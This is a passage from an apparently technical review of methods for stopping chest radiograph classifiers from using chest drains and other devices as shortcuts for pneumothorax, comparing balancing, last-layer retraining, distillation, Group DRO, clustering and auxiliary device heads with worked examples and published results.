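An error in a device label puts an image in the wrong group and gives it the wrong weight. Suppose a detector gets 15% of the drain labels wrong in each group of the 2,000-image example. It then marks 650 images as misaligned, of which 225 are really aligned. Weighting that balances the data by the detector's labels leaves the truly aligned images with 65% of the total weight, compared with 75% before weighting and 50% in a properly balanced set, so the drain remains a useful cue.

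The errors matter more when misaligned images are rare. With 95% of the images aligned, the same detector marks 370 as misaligned, but 285 of those are really aligned. As a result, weighting reduces the aligned images' share of the total weight only from 95% to 88%.

Errors are seldom spread so evenly. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, the coding agent set the drain detector's cut-off at 0.05 so that it would miss as few drains as possible. The detector missed none on held-out NEATX images, so all its mistakes there were false alarms. False alarms in disease-free patients put images without a drain into the group for drains without pneumothorax. That group then looks large enough, but many of its images have no drain and so can't teach the network to ignore one. The paper states that the predicted labels may have added noise.

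A detector that misses faint or small tubes causes the opposite problem. It puts treated patients in the untreated group, where weighting gives them more influence, and the network can keep using the faint tubes as a cue. A hospital planning to balance its own archive would probably gain more from a few days of checking the labels of apparently misaligned images than from a better weighting scheme.

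### The causal conditions for balancing

Balancing can fail even with perfect labels and plenty of images. Schrouff and colleagues used causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, to work out when it succeeds. In their terms, recognising a disease from a radiograph is an anti-causal task, because the disease produces the appearance that the model uses to predict it.

They divide what the image shows into features of the object to be recognised, here the lung signs of pneumothorax, and everything else, including the device and any feature that depends on both. In the original, unbalanced data, two requirements together are enough for balancing to work:

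- Among patients with the same disease status, the lung signs are unrelated to whether a device is present.
- Among patients with the same device status, everything else in the image is unrelated to the disease and to its lung signs.

If both requirements hold, the model with the lowest loss on the balanced data uses only the lung signs. Its average loss doesn't depend on how strongly devices and disease are linked at another hospital, and no other model does better across hospitals that differ in this link. Balancing may still work if one requirement fails, but it isn't guaranteed to.

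The team tested this on altered pictures of handwritten digits and on product reviews. For the digits, a network had to tell low numbers from high ones, and the shortcut was a band of coloured noise at the top of the picture. For the reviews, it had to predict whether readers found a review helpful, and the shortcut was altered spellings of common words. The table gives accuracy on data like the training data, then accuracy and worst-group accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

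| Training data | Accuracy, data like the training data | Accuracy, link removed | Worst-group accuracy, link removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour linked to label | 94% | 72% | 38% |
| Digits, balanced | 87% | 88% | 84% |
| Digits, balanced, but a second mark also predicts the label | 77% | 65% | 56% |
| Digits, balanced, but the colour depends on the label as well as the shortcut | 90% | 67% | 0% |
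| Reviews, only the label balanced | 66% | 56% | 9% |
| Reviews, label and shortcut balanced together | 57% | 58% | 40% |

In the simple digit task, balancing worked almost perfectly, and the team could no longer recover the colour from the network's internal features. In the review task, causation runs the other way, from the text to the label, and balancing made accuracy stable but discarded useful information. The two digit tasks where balancing failed are the important ones for chest radiographs.

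Balancing the training data by drain status does not address other signs that go with pneumothorax, such as an ECG lead, another tube or a film taken with the patient lying flat. The network could also still learn to predict pneumothorax from the drain's position, because doctors often aim a drain towards the top of the chest to remove air and towards the bottom to remove fluid.

The requirement on lung signs is also doubtful for drains, because many treated patients keep the pneumothorax label after the lung has re-expanded. Suppose a lung sign appears in 90% of untreated pneumothoraces, 60% of those treated with a drain and 10% of disease-free patients. In perfectly balanced data, the loss-minimising score for a patient without the sign is 0.10 without a drain and 0.31 with one. A network that fits these labels correctly will therefore triple its score for a normal-looking lung when a drain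 is present.

Labelling only visible pneumothoraces, as in SIIM-ACR, can fix that problem even though more careful balancing can't. This labelling also adds images to the group with a drain but no pneumothorax, which is often the smallest group.

Schrouff and colleagues also tried balancing on real photographs, again predicting blond hair in CelebA with perceived gender as the shortcut. Training on 4,096 balanced images raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Starting from a pretrained network narrowed the gap only a little. The team suspects that other, unbalanced attributes also predict hair colour.

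Balancing can be combined with a penalty that pushes scores to be similar with and without the shortcut. In the digit experiments, the combination helped greatly when the colour depended on both label and shortcut. When the second mark was present, adding the same penalty reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, apparently because the network came to rely on that mark alone. A team that adds such a penalty for drains should therefore also check whether the model relies on other tubes.

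There is little direct evidence on balancing for drains. The coding-agent study balanced its batches by drain status but also made several other changes, and Kina and Petersen did not include plain balancing in their comparison.

### Retraining only the last layer

Balancing a whole archive requires device labels for every image. A small balanced set is much easier to assemble, and several methods use one to correct a model trained on biased data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson introduced the best-known of these methods, deep feature reweighting, in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022).

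The method rests on the observation that standard training often teaches the encoder about the real object as well as the shortcut, even when the final score depends mainly on the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes the last layer as setting the importance of each feature for each class. On this view, a model that relies on drains has the right features and the wrong weights. The procedure has four steps:

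1. Train the network on all the data in the standard way.
2. Discard the classification head and freeze the encoder.
3. Run the encoder on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group, and save its list of numbers for each image.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the disease from those numbers, and use it as the new head.

A DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 numbers per image, so the new head has about a thousand weights to fit, which is far fewer than the millions in the full network but still a lot for a few hundred images. Izmailov and colleagues limit overfitting with a penalty that drives many of the weights to zero. They also repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

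Retraining the last layer can greatly improve worst-group accuracy on datasets with labelled images in all the groups. The usual test is Waterbirds, where a network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds and the background is the shortcut. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 69% to 91% on Waterbirds and from 44% to 89% on CelebA. It also brought the CelebA network that had fallen to 49% after long training on equally sampled groups back up to 85%, so that network still had the features for hair colour but was giving them too little weight.

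Izmailov and colleagues also retrained the last layer of networks already trained to do better on the worst-served group. These networks were at most one or two percentage points better than retrained networks that started from standard training, and some were worse. The team concludes that training for the worst-served group mostly improves the last layer rather than the encoder. If that held for chest drains, a hospital could keep its existing network and replace only the last layer.

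#### The result for chest drains

The team's chest radiograph experiment can't settle this question because it had no labelled group of disease-free patients with drains. The team trained a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14 and had drain labels only for the diseased images in the validation and test sets. The validation set contained 300 pneumothorax images with a drain, 204 without one, and 10,714 disease-free images with no drain labels.

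They therefore computed one AUROC for pneumothorax with a drain and another for pneumothorax without one, each against all the disease-free images, and reported the lower. They also could not build a balanced set for the new head, so they fitted it on the whole validation set as it was.

Retraining the last layer after standard training raised the lower AUROC from 0.688 to 0.716. When the original training had already given more weight to the rare pneumothorax images, with or without drains, retraining raised it from 0.713 to 0.725. Both gains are small. Weighting alone achieved nearly as much as retraining alone, and it needed no drain labels.

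Izmailov and colleagues found the chest model hard to improve and suggest that it may already weight its features correctly. A simpler explanation is that the new head was trained on data in which drains still predicted pneumothorax, so training did little to reduce its reliance on them. The team's stated aim for this dataset was to improve performance on patients without drains. They did not try to make the model disregard drains because, to their knowledge, the dataset had no healthy patients with one. Drain detectors that other teams have run on ChestX-ray14 suggest that such patients exist but that nobody had labelled them.

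Altering the images during training made a larger difference. With the last layer retrained in every case, the AUROC ranged from about 0.68 with unaltered training images to about 0.75 when the team blanked out a random rectangle in some of them. The rectangle may sometimes have covered the drain, which would force the network to use other parts of the image, but the experiment did not test that. Blanking lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, perhaps because the rectangle covered a larger share of the bird than of the background.

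Deep feature reweighting raised misaligned AUROC from 0.23 to 0.45 in Kina and Petersen's CheXpert benchmark, where all four groups have labels, but this is still below chance (0.5).

Schrouff and colleagues suggest that deep feature reweighting may work poorly because a simple head can remove the drain's influence only if the encoder represents the drain separately from the lung signs. Training the head on balanced data can't create that separation. They suspect the method works mainly with encoders pretrained on very large datasets.

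### A teacher trained on clean images

In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) train a "specialist teacher" on a small set of images without the shortcut, then use it to correct a second network, the student, as it trains on the larger biased dataset. The student is trained to match the teacher's predictions at several intermediate layers as well as at the final output.

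To get predictions from the middle of a network, the team attaches a linear probe to each intermediate layer. If the student's probe at layer i gives the class probabilities pᵢ and the teacher's gives qᵢ, the matching loss is

L_KD = Σ αᵢ D(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ),

where αᵢ is the weight given to layer i and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a yes-or-no label with probabilities p and q, it is p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). The total loss is

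L = λ₁L_CE + λ₂L_KD,

where L_CE is the usual classification loss. The team sets both λ values to 1. After each pass through the data, they freeze the student and update its probes so that these keep up with its changing features.

A network that uses an easy shortcut tends to become confident too early. If the teacher gives a pneumothorax image a probability of 0.60 at some layer and the student gives it 0.95 because of a tube, the divergence is 0.33. If the student gave it 0.65, the divergence would be only 0.005. The matching loss therefore discourages the student from being much more confident than the teacher, which has never learned the shortcut.

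#### Artificial shortcuts and real drains

The chest experiments use 2,914 CheXpert training images, half with pneumothorax and half labelled "No Finding", and an outside test set of 1,000 images from MIMIC-CXR. The team also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions and on synthetic brain scans.

The chest radiograph shortcuts in the study were all artificial: faint random noise across the whole image, or a small square in either a fixed or a random place. CheXpert images also contain real chest drains, but the team neither labelled nor controlled for them. The "clean" images used to train the teacher lacked the artificial shortcuts but may well have included drains, in which case the teacher could have learned the drain shortcut and passed it on.

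The main measure is the gap in sensitivity between diseased images with the shortcut, as in training, and those without it. A gap of zero means the shortcut doesn't affect sensitivity. The next table gives this gap for CheXpert when the added mark followed the disease label closely (95%) and more loosely (75%). CutMix replaces part of each training image with a patch from another. Group DRO trains the model to do better on the group where it performs worst, and Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that a first model got wrong.

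| Method | Noise, 95% | Fixed square, 95% | Random square, 95% | Noise, 75% | Fixed square, 75% | Random square, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Group DRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Specialist teacher | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

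At 95%, the teacher performed far better than the other methods on the noise and the fixed square. At 75%, the proportion in the 2,000-image example, CutMix performed about as well as the teacher on the squares, and it needs neither a teacher nor a clean set. No method fully corrected for the noise, where even a network trained without any added shortcut had a gap of 0.13.

The comparison does not include plain balancing. The closest methods are Group DRO and Just Train Twice, which the team ran with recommended settings and did not tune for these data. Group DRO was worse than standard training in several columns, which suggests that tuning would have helped. The teacher also provides extra information from a fifth of the training images in a clean state. A fairer test would give the other methods the same images, for example to retrain the last layer.

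The method has an advantage over balancing when groups are empty. In one set of experiments, the added mark matched the disease label perfectly, so balancing had no mismatched images to sample or weight. Boland and colleagues tested the networks on images where the mark was equally common with and without pneumothorax. With the fixed square, standard training had an AUROC of 0.53 and the student network had 0.75, about the same as a network trained without the square (0.76). On unmarked MIMIC-CXR images, the student had 0.76 and standard training had 0.55.

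Matching the intermediate layers was essential. The sensitivity gap for the fixed square was 0.66 when the team matched only the final output and 0.08 when they also matched five intermediate layers. This result is compatible with deep feature reweighting, where changing the last layer is supposed to be enough, because the new head in that method learns only from balanced data, whereas the student learns throughout training from biased labels that reward the shortcut.

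#### Collecting a clean set for drains

Archives lack pneumothorax images without drains, so someone would have to collect them to train a specialist teacher that reduces reliance on drains. The set can be small, since a teacher trained on 56 images substantially reduced the bias in the skin experiments. Images from another hospital are less efficient. A teacher trained on about 400 MIMIC-CXR images guided a CheXpert student less well than one trained on fewer CheXpert images.

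A few drains missed when screening the teacher's images might not matter much. When Boland and colleagues left the randomly placed square in 15% of the teacher's diseased images, the student did about as well as a network trained on clean data. With the noise or the fixed square, 5% was enough to visibly harm performance. A drain varies in position like the random square, but it is larger and easier to recognise, so it is unclear which result applies. The team recommends first removing the most obvious shortcuts, such as treatment devices, when collecting teacher images.

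## Group-robust optimisation

Balancing gives each group a fixed weight, regardless of how hard the group is. An untreated pneumothorax can be small and easy to overlook, so a network may still do badly on these images even when they count as much as every other group. Group-robust optimisation adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to groups with a high loss.

The standard method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a stable training algorithm for it and showed why it can fail in large networks.

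### The objective and the update

Standard training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO minimises the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest one:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, n_g is the number of training images in group g, and ℓ is the loss for one image.

In the 2,000-image example, the model that scores each image 0.75 or 0.25 based only on the drain has a lower average loss than an uninformed model that scores every image 0.5. But its loss is 0.29 in the aligned groups and 1.39 in the misaligned ones, so its worst-group loss is twice that of the uninformed model, which has a loss of 0.69 in all four groups.

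As with balancing, the groups have to be defined by both disease and device. If a team divided the images by drain status alone, the same model would have a loss of 0.56 in both groups, and Group DRO would encourage the shortcut just as standard training does.

Training only on the worst group at each step is unstable, because the worst group keeps changing. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjust them gradually:

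q_g ← q_g exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h exp(ηL_h).

L_g is the current loss in group g, and the step size η controls how fast the weights change. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the weighted loss. The table shows one update from equal weights with η = 1.

| Group | Loss | exp(loss) | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with drain | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
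| Pneumothorax without drain | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Drain without pneumothorax | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the weight of the untreated pneumothoraces to 0.55, and after ten updates it would be 0.95. In practice, the loss in that group usually falls as its weight grows, and another group may then have the highest loss. The extra calculations add less than 5% to the training time.

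### Why the network must not fit every image

Like weighting, Group DRO can fail when the network memorises the training data. Once a large network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is close to zero in all four groups, so Group DRO has almost nothing left to improve.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this with a ResNet-50 on the bird photographs in Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs in CelebA. At the usual settings, both standard training and Group DRO classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group. The team then limited the network either by multiplying the penalty on large parameters by 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or by stopping training after a single pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images.

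| Setting | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, long training | 60% | 77% | 41% | 41% |
| Strong penalty | 21% | 85% | 38% | 87% |
| One pass through the data | 7% | 86% | 25% | 88% |

Limiting how closely the network could fit the training images made standard training worse. A network that cannot fit every image makes some errors, and the average loss is lowest when most of them fall in the rare groups. Group DRO prevents this. Without a limit, it helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. With one, it did far better than standard training on both, and average accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points.

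Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15 percentage points in the smallest group and by one in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant to tune. For groups of 950 and 50 images with C = 2, the additions are 0.06 and 0.28, so training can concentrate on the small group even while its loss is slightly lower than the large group's. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 85% to 91%, while average accuracy fell from 97% to 94%. The worst-group gain on CelebA was only one point. A larger C worsened performance on the large groups.

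A limit that is too weak may also explain why untuned Group DRO sometimes did worse than standard training in the experiments with artificial marks on CheXpert images, though no one has checked this.

### Differences from fixed balancing

Group DRO and balancing give groups similar weights when the groups are equally hard, but different weights when a group is harder than expected from its size. Sagawa and colleagues compared the two methods after tuning the penalty and the stopping point for each. Balancing, by sampling every group equally often, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88% on Waterbirds and 83% on CelebA, while Group DRO reached 91% and 89%. The differences are 1.5 to 2 times their standard error, and Group DRO had one more setting to tune.

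The gap was much wider in a language task, where a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another and could use words such as "never" as a shortcut. Group DRO reached 78%, compared with 66% for standard training and 65% for balancing. Balancing had favoured the rarest group, and the model did badly on the others.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that, if the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same answer as Group DRO. A convex loss has no local minimum worse than the best solution, so training cannot get stuck in one. Neural network losses are not convex, and the team gives a small counterexample in which no fixed weights work. Even where the right weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the Group DRO problem.

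### Wrong and imprecise labels

Group DRO keeps raising a group's weight while that group's loss stays high, whatever the reason. If the loss is high because many of the group's labels are wrong, the network trains hardest on those wrong labels.

The radiologist's review of ChestX-ray14 found that only about 60% of the pneumothorax labels on undrained images were right, which suggests how this could affect untreated patients. Suppose this rate applies to the 2,000-image example, the other labels are correct, and the network recognises every visible pneumothorax. Of the 250 undrained images labelled pneumothorax, 100 would then look the same as the 750 disease-free images without a drain. These labelling errors would give a healthy patient without a drain a score of 0.12 under standard training and 0.29 if the four groups were balanced. Group DRO would raise the score to 0.35, nearly three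 times the standard result, because the two undrained groups have equal loss only at that score.

Group-robust training may still help when the device label is imprecise. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without the label for sex. They instead used a related attribute, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones such as glasses, making 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy was 79%, compared with 87% with the correct attribute and 38% with standard training. This is mildly encouraging for a team that wants to correct for drains but has only CheXpert's "Support Devices" label. However, lipstick is a close stand-in for sex in celebrity photographs, whereas most images with a support device have no drain.

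### Just Train Twice

Some methods look for the neglected images without using device labels. Just Train Twice treats the images that a first network misclassifies as the neglected ones. It trains that network in the standard way, then trains a second network with extra weight on those images (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*).

The method works perfectly if the first network uses only the drain. In the 2,000-image example, that network would misclassify exactly the 500 misaligned images. Counting each of these three times would give every group a total of 750, just as balancing with correct labels would.

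The first network therefore has to be biased, and it must not fit all its training images, or it will make no errors to collect. It also should not be too accurate. If 100 of the untreated images have wrong labels, they make up a fifth of the errors of a network that relies only on drains. A network that classified the lungs correctly in every group would misclassify only those 100, and all the extra weight in training the second network would then fall on false labels.

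Difficult images cause a similar problem. A network might miss a treated pneumothorax because the lung has almost re-expanded and the tube is faint. Giving that image more weight strengthens the link between drains and disease that the method is meant to weaken. The list of errors does not distinguish untreated patients from mislabelled images or poor exposures.

### GEORGE

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, look for hidden groups in the encoder's output. Their method, GEORGE, has four steps:

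1. Train a network in the standard way.
2. Run the encoder on every training image and compress its output to one or two numbers.
3. Within each class, sort the images into clusters with similar values. A measure of how well the clusters separate determines their number.
4. Train a new network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The clusters probably exist. If the encoder produced the same distribution of outputs for pneumothoraces with and without a drain, the head would be equally accurate on both, so a large difference in accuracy implies that the encoder's output separates them to some degree. The earlier clustering of ChestX-ray14 images supports this, since drains were common in one cluster of pneumothorax images and much rarer in another.

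Sohoni and colleagues mention chest drains only to motivate their method, GEORGE, which they tested on photographs of birds, celebrities and skin lesions and on handwritten digits. GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 76% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 54% on CelebA. Group DRO with the true groups reached 89% on CelebA.

The clusters explain much of the shortfall on CelebA. One cluster held 88% of the blond men, but only about 14% of its images showed blond men. For this dataset, the clustering used a single number that reflects how far an image lies on the wrong side of the first network's decision boundary. The cluster was therefore close to a list of that network's errors, and it has the same weakness as Just Train Twice.

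When the team clustered the output of a different encoder, pretrained on a very large collection of images, blond men made up 93% of their cluster and worst-group accuracy rose to 87%. This encoder did worse than the original on the other datasets. The automatic measure of cluster quality was also low for this encoder on CelebA, where it worked best, so a hospital without group labels could not have known to use it.

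The skin lesion results are the closest to the problem with drains. Almost half the benign images show a coloured patch, which a network can use as a sign that the lesion is harmless. With standard training, AUROC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign images were limited to those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were limited to lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose. GEORGE identified these groups fairly well, but neither it nor group DRO with the true patch labels improved the results for either group, and both methods lowered the overall AUROC to about 0.93.

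Sohoni and colleagues suspect that these lesions are harder to tell from cancer, since even Group DRO with the true labels could not substantially reduce the training loss on images without a patch. Small untreated pneumothoraces could also be harder to classify. If so, giving them more weight would lower accuracy on other patients and improve it little on these.

Clustering can still help to find a problem. For the standard CelebA network, accuracy in the worst cluster was 57%, well above the true worst-group accuracy of 40% but far enough below the overall 96% to alert someone who had no group labels. A team could then label some images from that cluster by hand. Group labels on the validation images are also useful. Using them to choose the stopping point for GEORGE on Waterbirds raised worst-group accuracy from 76% to 84%.

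### Group DRO with real devices

Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested Group DRO on CheXpert images with real support devices. The disease was pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, and the devices included pacemakers as well as tubes. The team selected the images so that devices and disease went together:

| | Device present | Device absent |
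|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 2,600 | 260 |
| Healthy | 350 | 3,456 |

About 91% of the images are aligned. With a ResNet-50, Group DRO was more accurate than standard training in both misaligned groups and about as accurate in the aligned ones. These accuracies appear only in a chart. If the counts cover the whole dataset, the 20% test set contained only about 52 patients with an effusion and no device.

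The main measure of device dependence compares each radiograph with an altered version. Kumar and colleagues trained an image generator to reverse the classifier's decision while changing the radiograph as little as possible. They then ran a device detector on both images and recorded the difference between its outputs. A large difference means that the generator reversed the decision by adding or removing a device.

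The average difference was 0.76 with standard training and 0.22 with Group DRO. Example images were consistent with these results. The generator erased the device from images of sick patients for the standard network, but for the Group DRO network it left the device in place and changed the parts of the lung where fluid collects.

This is the best direct evidence that Group DRO can reduce reliance on real devices, but the measure has weaknesses. The detector had an AUROC of only 0.82, while effusion status alone would predict a device with an AUROC of about 0.91 in a dataset with these proportions. The measure also depends on which change the generator makes. The generator might alter only the fluid even if the network uses both the fluid and the device. Erasing only the device and recording the change in the disease score would have been a more direct test.

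The team did not include balancing in the comparison. Because the groups were so unequal, giving the misaligned images more weight might have achieved the same result, so the study shows an advantage only over standard training.

### Pneumothorax with any support device

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison with weighting, although for Just Train Twice rather than Group DRO. The models were trained to separate pneumothorax from "No Finding" in CheXpert, with any support device as the shortcut. According to CheXpert's labels, about 96% of the training and validation images with pneumothorax showed a device, compared with about 1% of those without pneumothorax. The test set had at least 416 images in each of the four groups, far more than in most studies of devices.

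The team labelled only 40 images by hand, ten from each group. A pretrained encoder, BiomedCLIP, turned each image into a list of numbers. The team averaged these lists separately for labelled images with and without a device, then gave every other training image the device label of the closer average.

SpurCon, the team's method, leaves the encoder frozen and trains a small network on top of it. Training makes the network's outputs more similar for images with the same disease status and less similar for images with different disease statuses. It does the most to increase similarity between two images of the same patient with the same disease status, one with a device and one without. A logistic regression, weighted so that all four groups count equally, then makes the final prediction.

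| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the frozen encoder | 35.6% | 63.9% | 0.690 |
| The same, with the four groups weighted equally | 71.0% | 80.0% | 0.888 |
| Just Train Twice | 57.3% | 71.1% | 0.787 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 58.6% | 69.3% | 0.755 |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 80.7% | 0.889 |

Equal weighting accounts for nearly all of the improvement. SpurCon adds two percentage points, about one standard error for a group of 416 images. Weighting probably works well here because the encoder is frozen and the classifier has only about 500 parameters, so it cannot easily memorise the 246 training images labelled as pneumothorax without a device.

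Just Train Twice did much worse than weighting, but the comparison isn't fair. Just Train Twice used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, while the logistic regression used an encoder pretrained on medical images. Some of the 14-point difference must come from the encoder, but the experiment can't show how much.

The results in the first row are also surprisingly poor. When Nadir and colleagues recalculated average accuracy with the groups in their training proportions, where 97% of images are aligned, the unweighted classifier reached 76% and the weighted one 84%. A model that looked only at the device would reach about 97%. The unweighted classifier must therefore have had another problem, perhaps because the test images differed from the training images, so the 35-point gain overstates how much weighting reduced reliance on the shortcut.

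The predicted device labels had a high AUROC (0.973), but they placed only 307 training and validation images in the group with pneumothorax and no device, compared with 690 under CheXpert's own labels. More than half of those 690 images were therefore in the wrong group, which would weaken both balancing and Group DRO.

### Nine methods on demographic groups

The largest comparison of worst-group methods on chest radiographs grouped patients by age, sex, and race and ethnicity rather than by support devices. Zhang and colleagues tested standard training and nine alternatives on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, using a DenseNet-121 to predict pneumothorax, fracture or "No Finding". The alternatives included balancing, Group DRO, Just Train Twice and a method in which a second network learns which images to emphasise. For each method, the team chose the settings that gave the highest worst-group AUROC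 on the validation images.

No method did significantly better than balancing for the worst-served group on any measure. Just Train Twice seemed to do worse, and its scores were less reliable as probabilities. Balancing beat standard training only in some cases.

Label errors may be part of the reason. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that a program had labelled "No Finding" and agreed with only 64% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80, and the models also performed worst on older patients. Giving a group more weight can't correct its labels, and Just Train Twice would give more weight to many mislabelled images that the first network had classified correctly.

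These results apply only partly to devices. Zhang and colleagues grouped patients by demographic attribute alone, whereas a correction for drains must group them by both drain and disease. A drain is also a much stronger clue to pneumothorax than sex or age. Much of the gap between demographic groups may come from harder images or worse labels, which reweighting can do little about, while part of the gap between treated and untreated patients comes from the shortcut itself. A worst-group method can therefore help more with drains, as the results for pleural effusion suggest.

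The finding that simple balancing is hard to beat probably carries over to chest radiographs. It agrees with the SpurCon experiment, and Group DRO's advantage on photographs was only a few points. Both methods need the same device labels, so a team that has them can try balancing first. Group DRO is worth the extra tuning if one of the four groups still has a high loss after balancing and someone has checked that group's labels are right.

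## Auxiliary device-prediction heads

Balancing and Group DRO use device labels to decide how much each training image counts. An auxiliary head instead trains the network to predict those labels, so it outputs the probability that the image shows a device as well as a disease score. Learning to recognise a drain as a device is meant to stop the network from treating it as a sign of pneumothorax.

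### How the second head changes training

Both heads work from the same encoder output. Training minimises

L = L_disease + λL_device,

where L_disease is the usual loss for the disease score, L_device is the same kind of loss for the device score, and λ sets how much the device task counts. With λ = 0, this is standard training. At each step, the encoder's parameters move to reduce both losses, but the disease head's parameters affect only the disease loss. The device labels can therefore change what the encoder produces, but they put no direct pressure on how the disease head uses it.

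A variation on the 2,000-image example shows what this can achieve. Suppose a lung sign appears in 75% of patients with pneumothorax and 25% of those without, whether or not they have a drain. The sign multiplies the odds of pneumothorax by 3 when it is present and by 1/3 when it is absent. In these data, the drain is exactly as informative, so these scores minimise the disease loss:

| | Lung sign present | Lung sign absent |
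|---|---|---|
| Drain present | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Drain absent | 0.50 | 0.10 |

An encoder trained only on the disease could compress each image to a single number representing this score. It would then give the same output for an untreated patient with the lung sign and a treated patient without it, and no later head could tell them apart. Adding a device head makes the encoder distinguish them, because only the treated patient has a drain. A new disease head fitted to balanced data could then give the untreated patient 0.75 and the treated patient 0.25.

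Schrouff and colleagues suspect that deep feature reweighting fails when the encoder does not represent the drain separately from the lung signs. An auxiliary head might therefore help, but combining the two methods seems to be untested for drains.

Without that extra step, adding the device head may have little effect. The disease head still trains on unbalanced data, where its loss is lowest when it scores both patients 0.50. If the encoder is large enough to serve both tasks, the total loss is lowest when each head's loss is at its own minimum, so the disease score depends on the drain as much as before.

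The device head could also increase the model's reliance on devices. A network trained only on disease labels may learn to find only thick, obvious tubes. Device labels teach it to find faint and partly hidden ones too, so the disease head can then use the drain in patients where it previously had to rely on the lungs. The loss does not penalize this. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection to multitask learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, because the network can still exploit shortcuts in any of them.

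To find out which effect dominates, researchers would need to train the same network with and without a device head and compare the two on all four groups. The most closely related studies do not make this full comparison.

### The device label in CheXpert

Many chest radiograph models already have a rough version of a device head. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR use the same 14 labels, including "Support Devices", so a network trained to predict all 14 learns to detect devices along with diseases. The 14 labels in ChestX-ray14 are all diseases or abnormal findings, so a network trained only on those has no device head.

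The CheXpert device label covers every kind of device, so it is a poor substitute for a drain label. If the untreated patient in the example above had a catheter, both patients would have the same device label, and the device head would not train the encoder to separate them. More than half of CheXpert studies are positive for this label, so such pairs must be common.

Jabbour and colleagues tested networks pretrained on all 14 labels, mostly against demographic shortcuts. They used radiographs from 1,296 patients whose lungs had suddenly stopped supplying enough oxygen, and trained a DenseNet-121 to recognise heart failure. In each training set, one attribute (age, sex, body mass index, race or the presence of a pacemaker) matched the diagnosis perfectly. None of these attributes was correlated with heart failure in the test set of 111 patients.

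The team pretrained the network on the 14 labels, also trained it to recognise pneumonia in data without the skew, then froze the encoder and fitted only the last layer to the skewed heart failure labels. This worked better than pretraining on the 14 labels and then retraining every layer on the skewed data. With age as the shortcut, it gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.66 for standard training without the chest radiograph pretraining. Learning many findings at once, including devices, evidently did not stop a network from picking up a new shortcut when all its layers could change.

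The pacemaker results are harder to interpret. A network learned to detect pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.97 from fewer than 1,000 training patients, so the shortcut was easy to find. Yet the network trained on pacemaker-skewed data recognised heart failure no worse than one trained on unskewed data. Only 9% of the patients had a pacemaker and the error bars were wide, so the comparison could have missed a sizeable effect.

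### Equal performance with a separate drain detector

Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, report a pneumothorax classifier that performed equally well with and without drains. Their system also detects drains, but it uses a DenseNet-121 with its own encoder for this, and the team trained each network separately. The drain labels therefore could not have influenced the pneumothorax classifier's features, so they do not explain its equal performance.

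The team, mostly from IBM, built three pneumothorax models. The first, called the full-image model, is a DenseNet-121 that takes the image cropped to the lungs. The second, the patch model, takes four regions, the top and bottom of each lung, where small pneumothoraces are most likely. The third is a U-Net, a segmentation network that outlines the pneumothorax.

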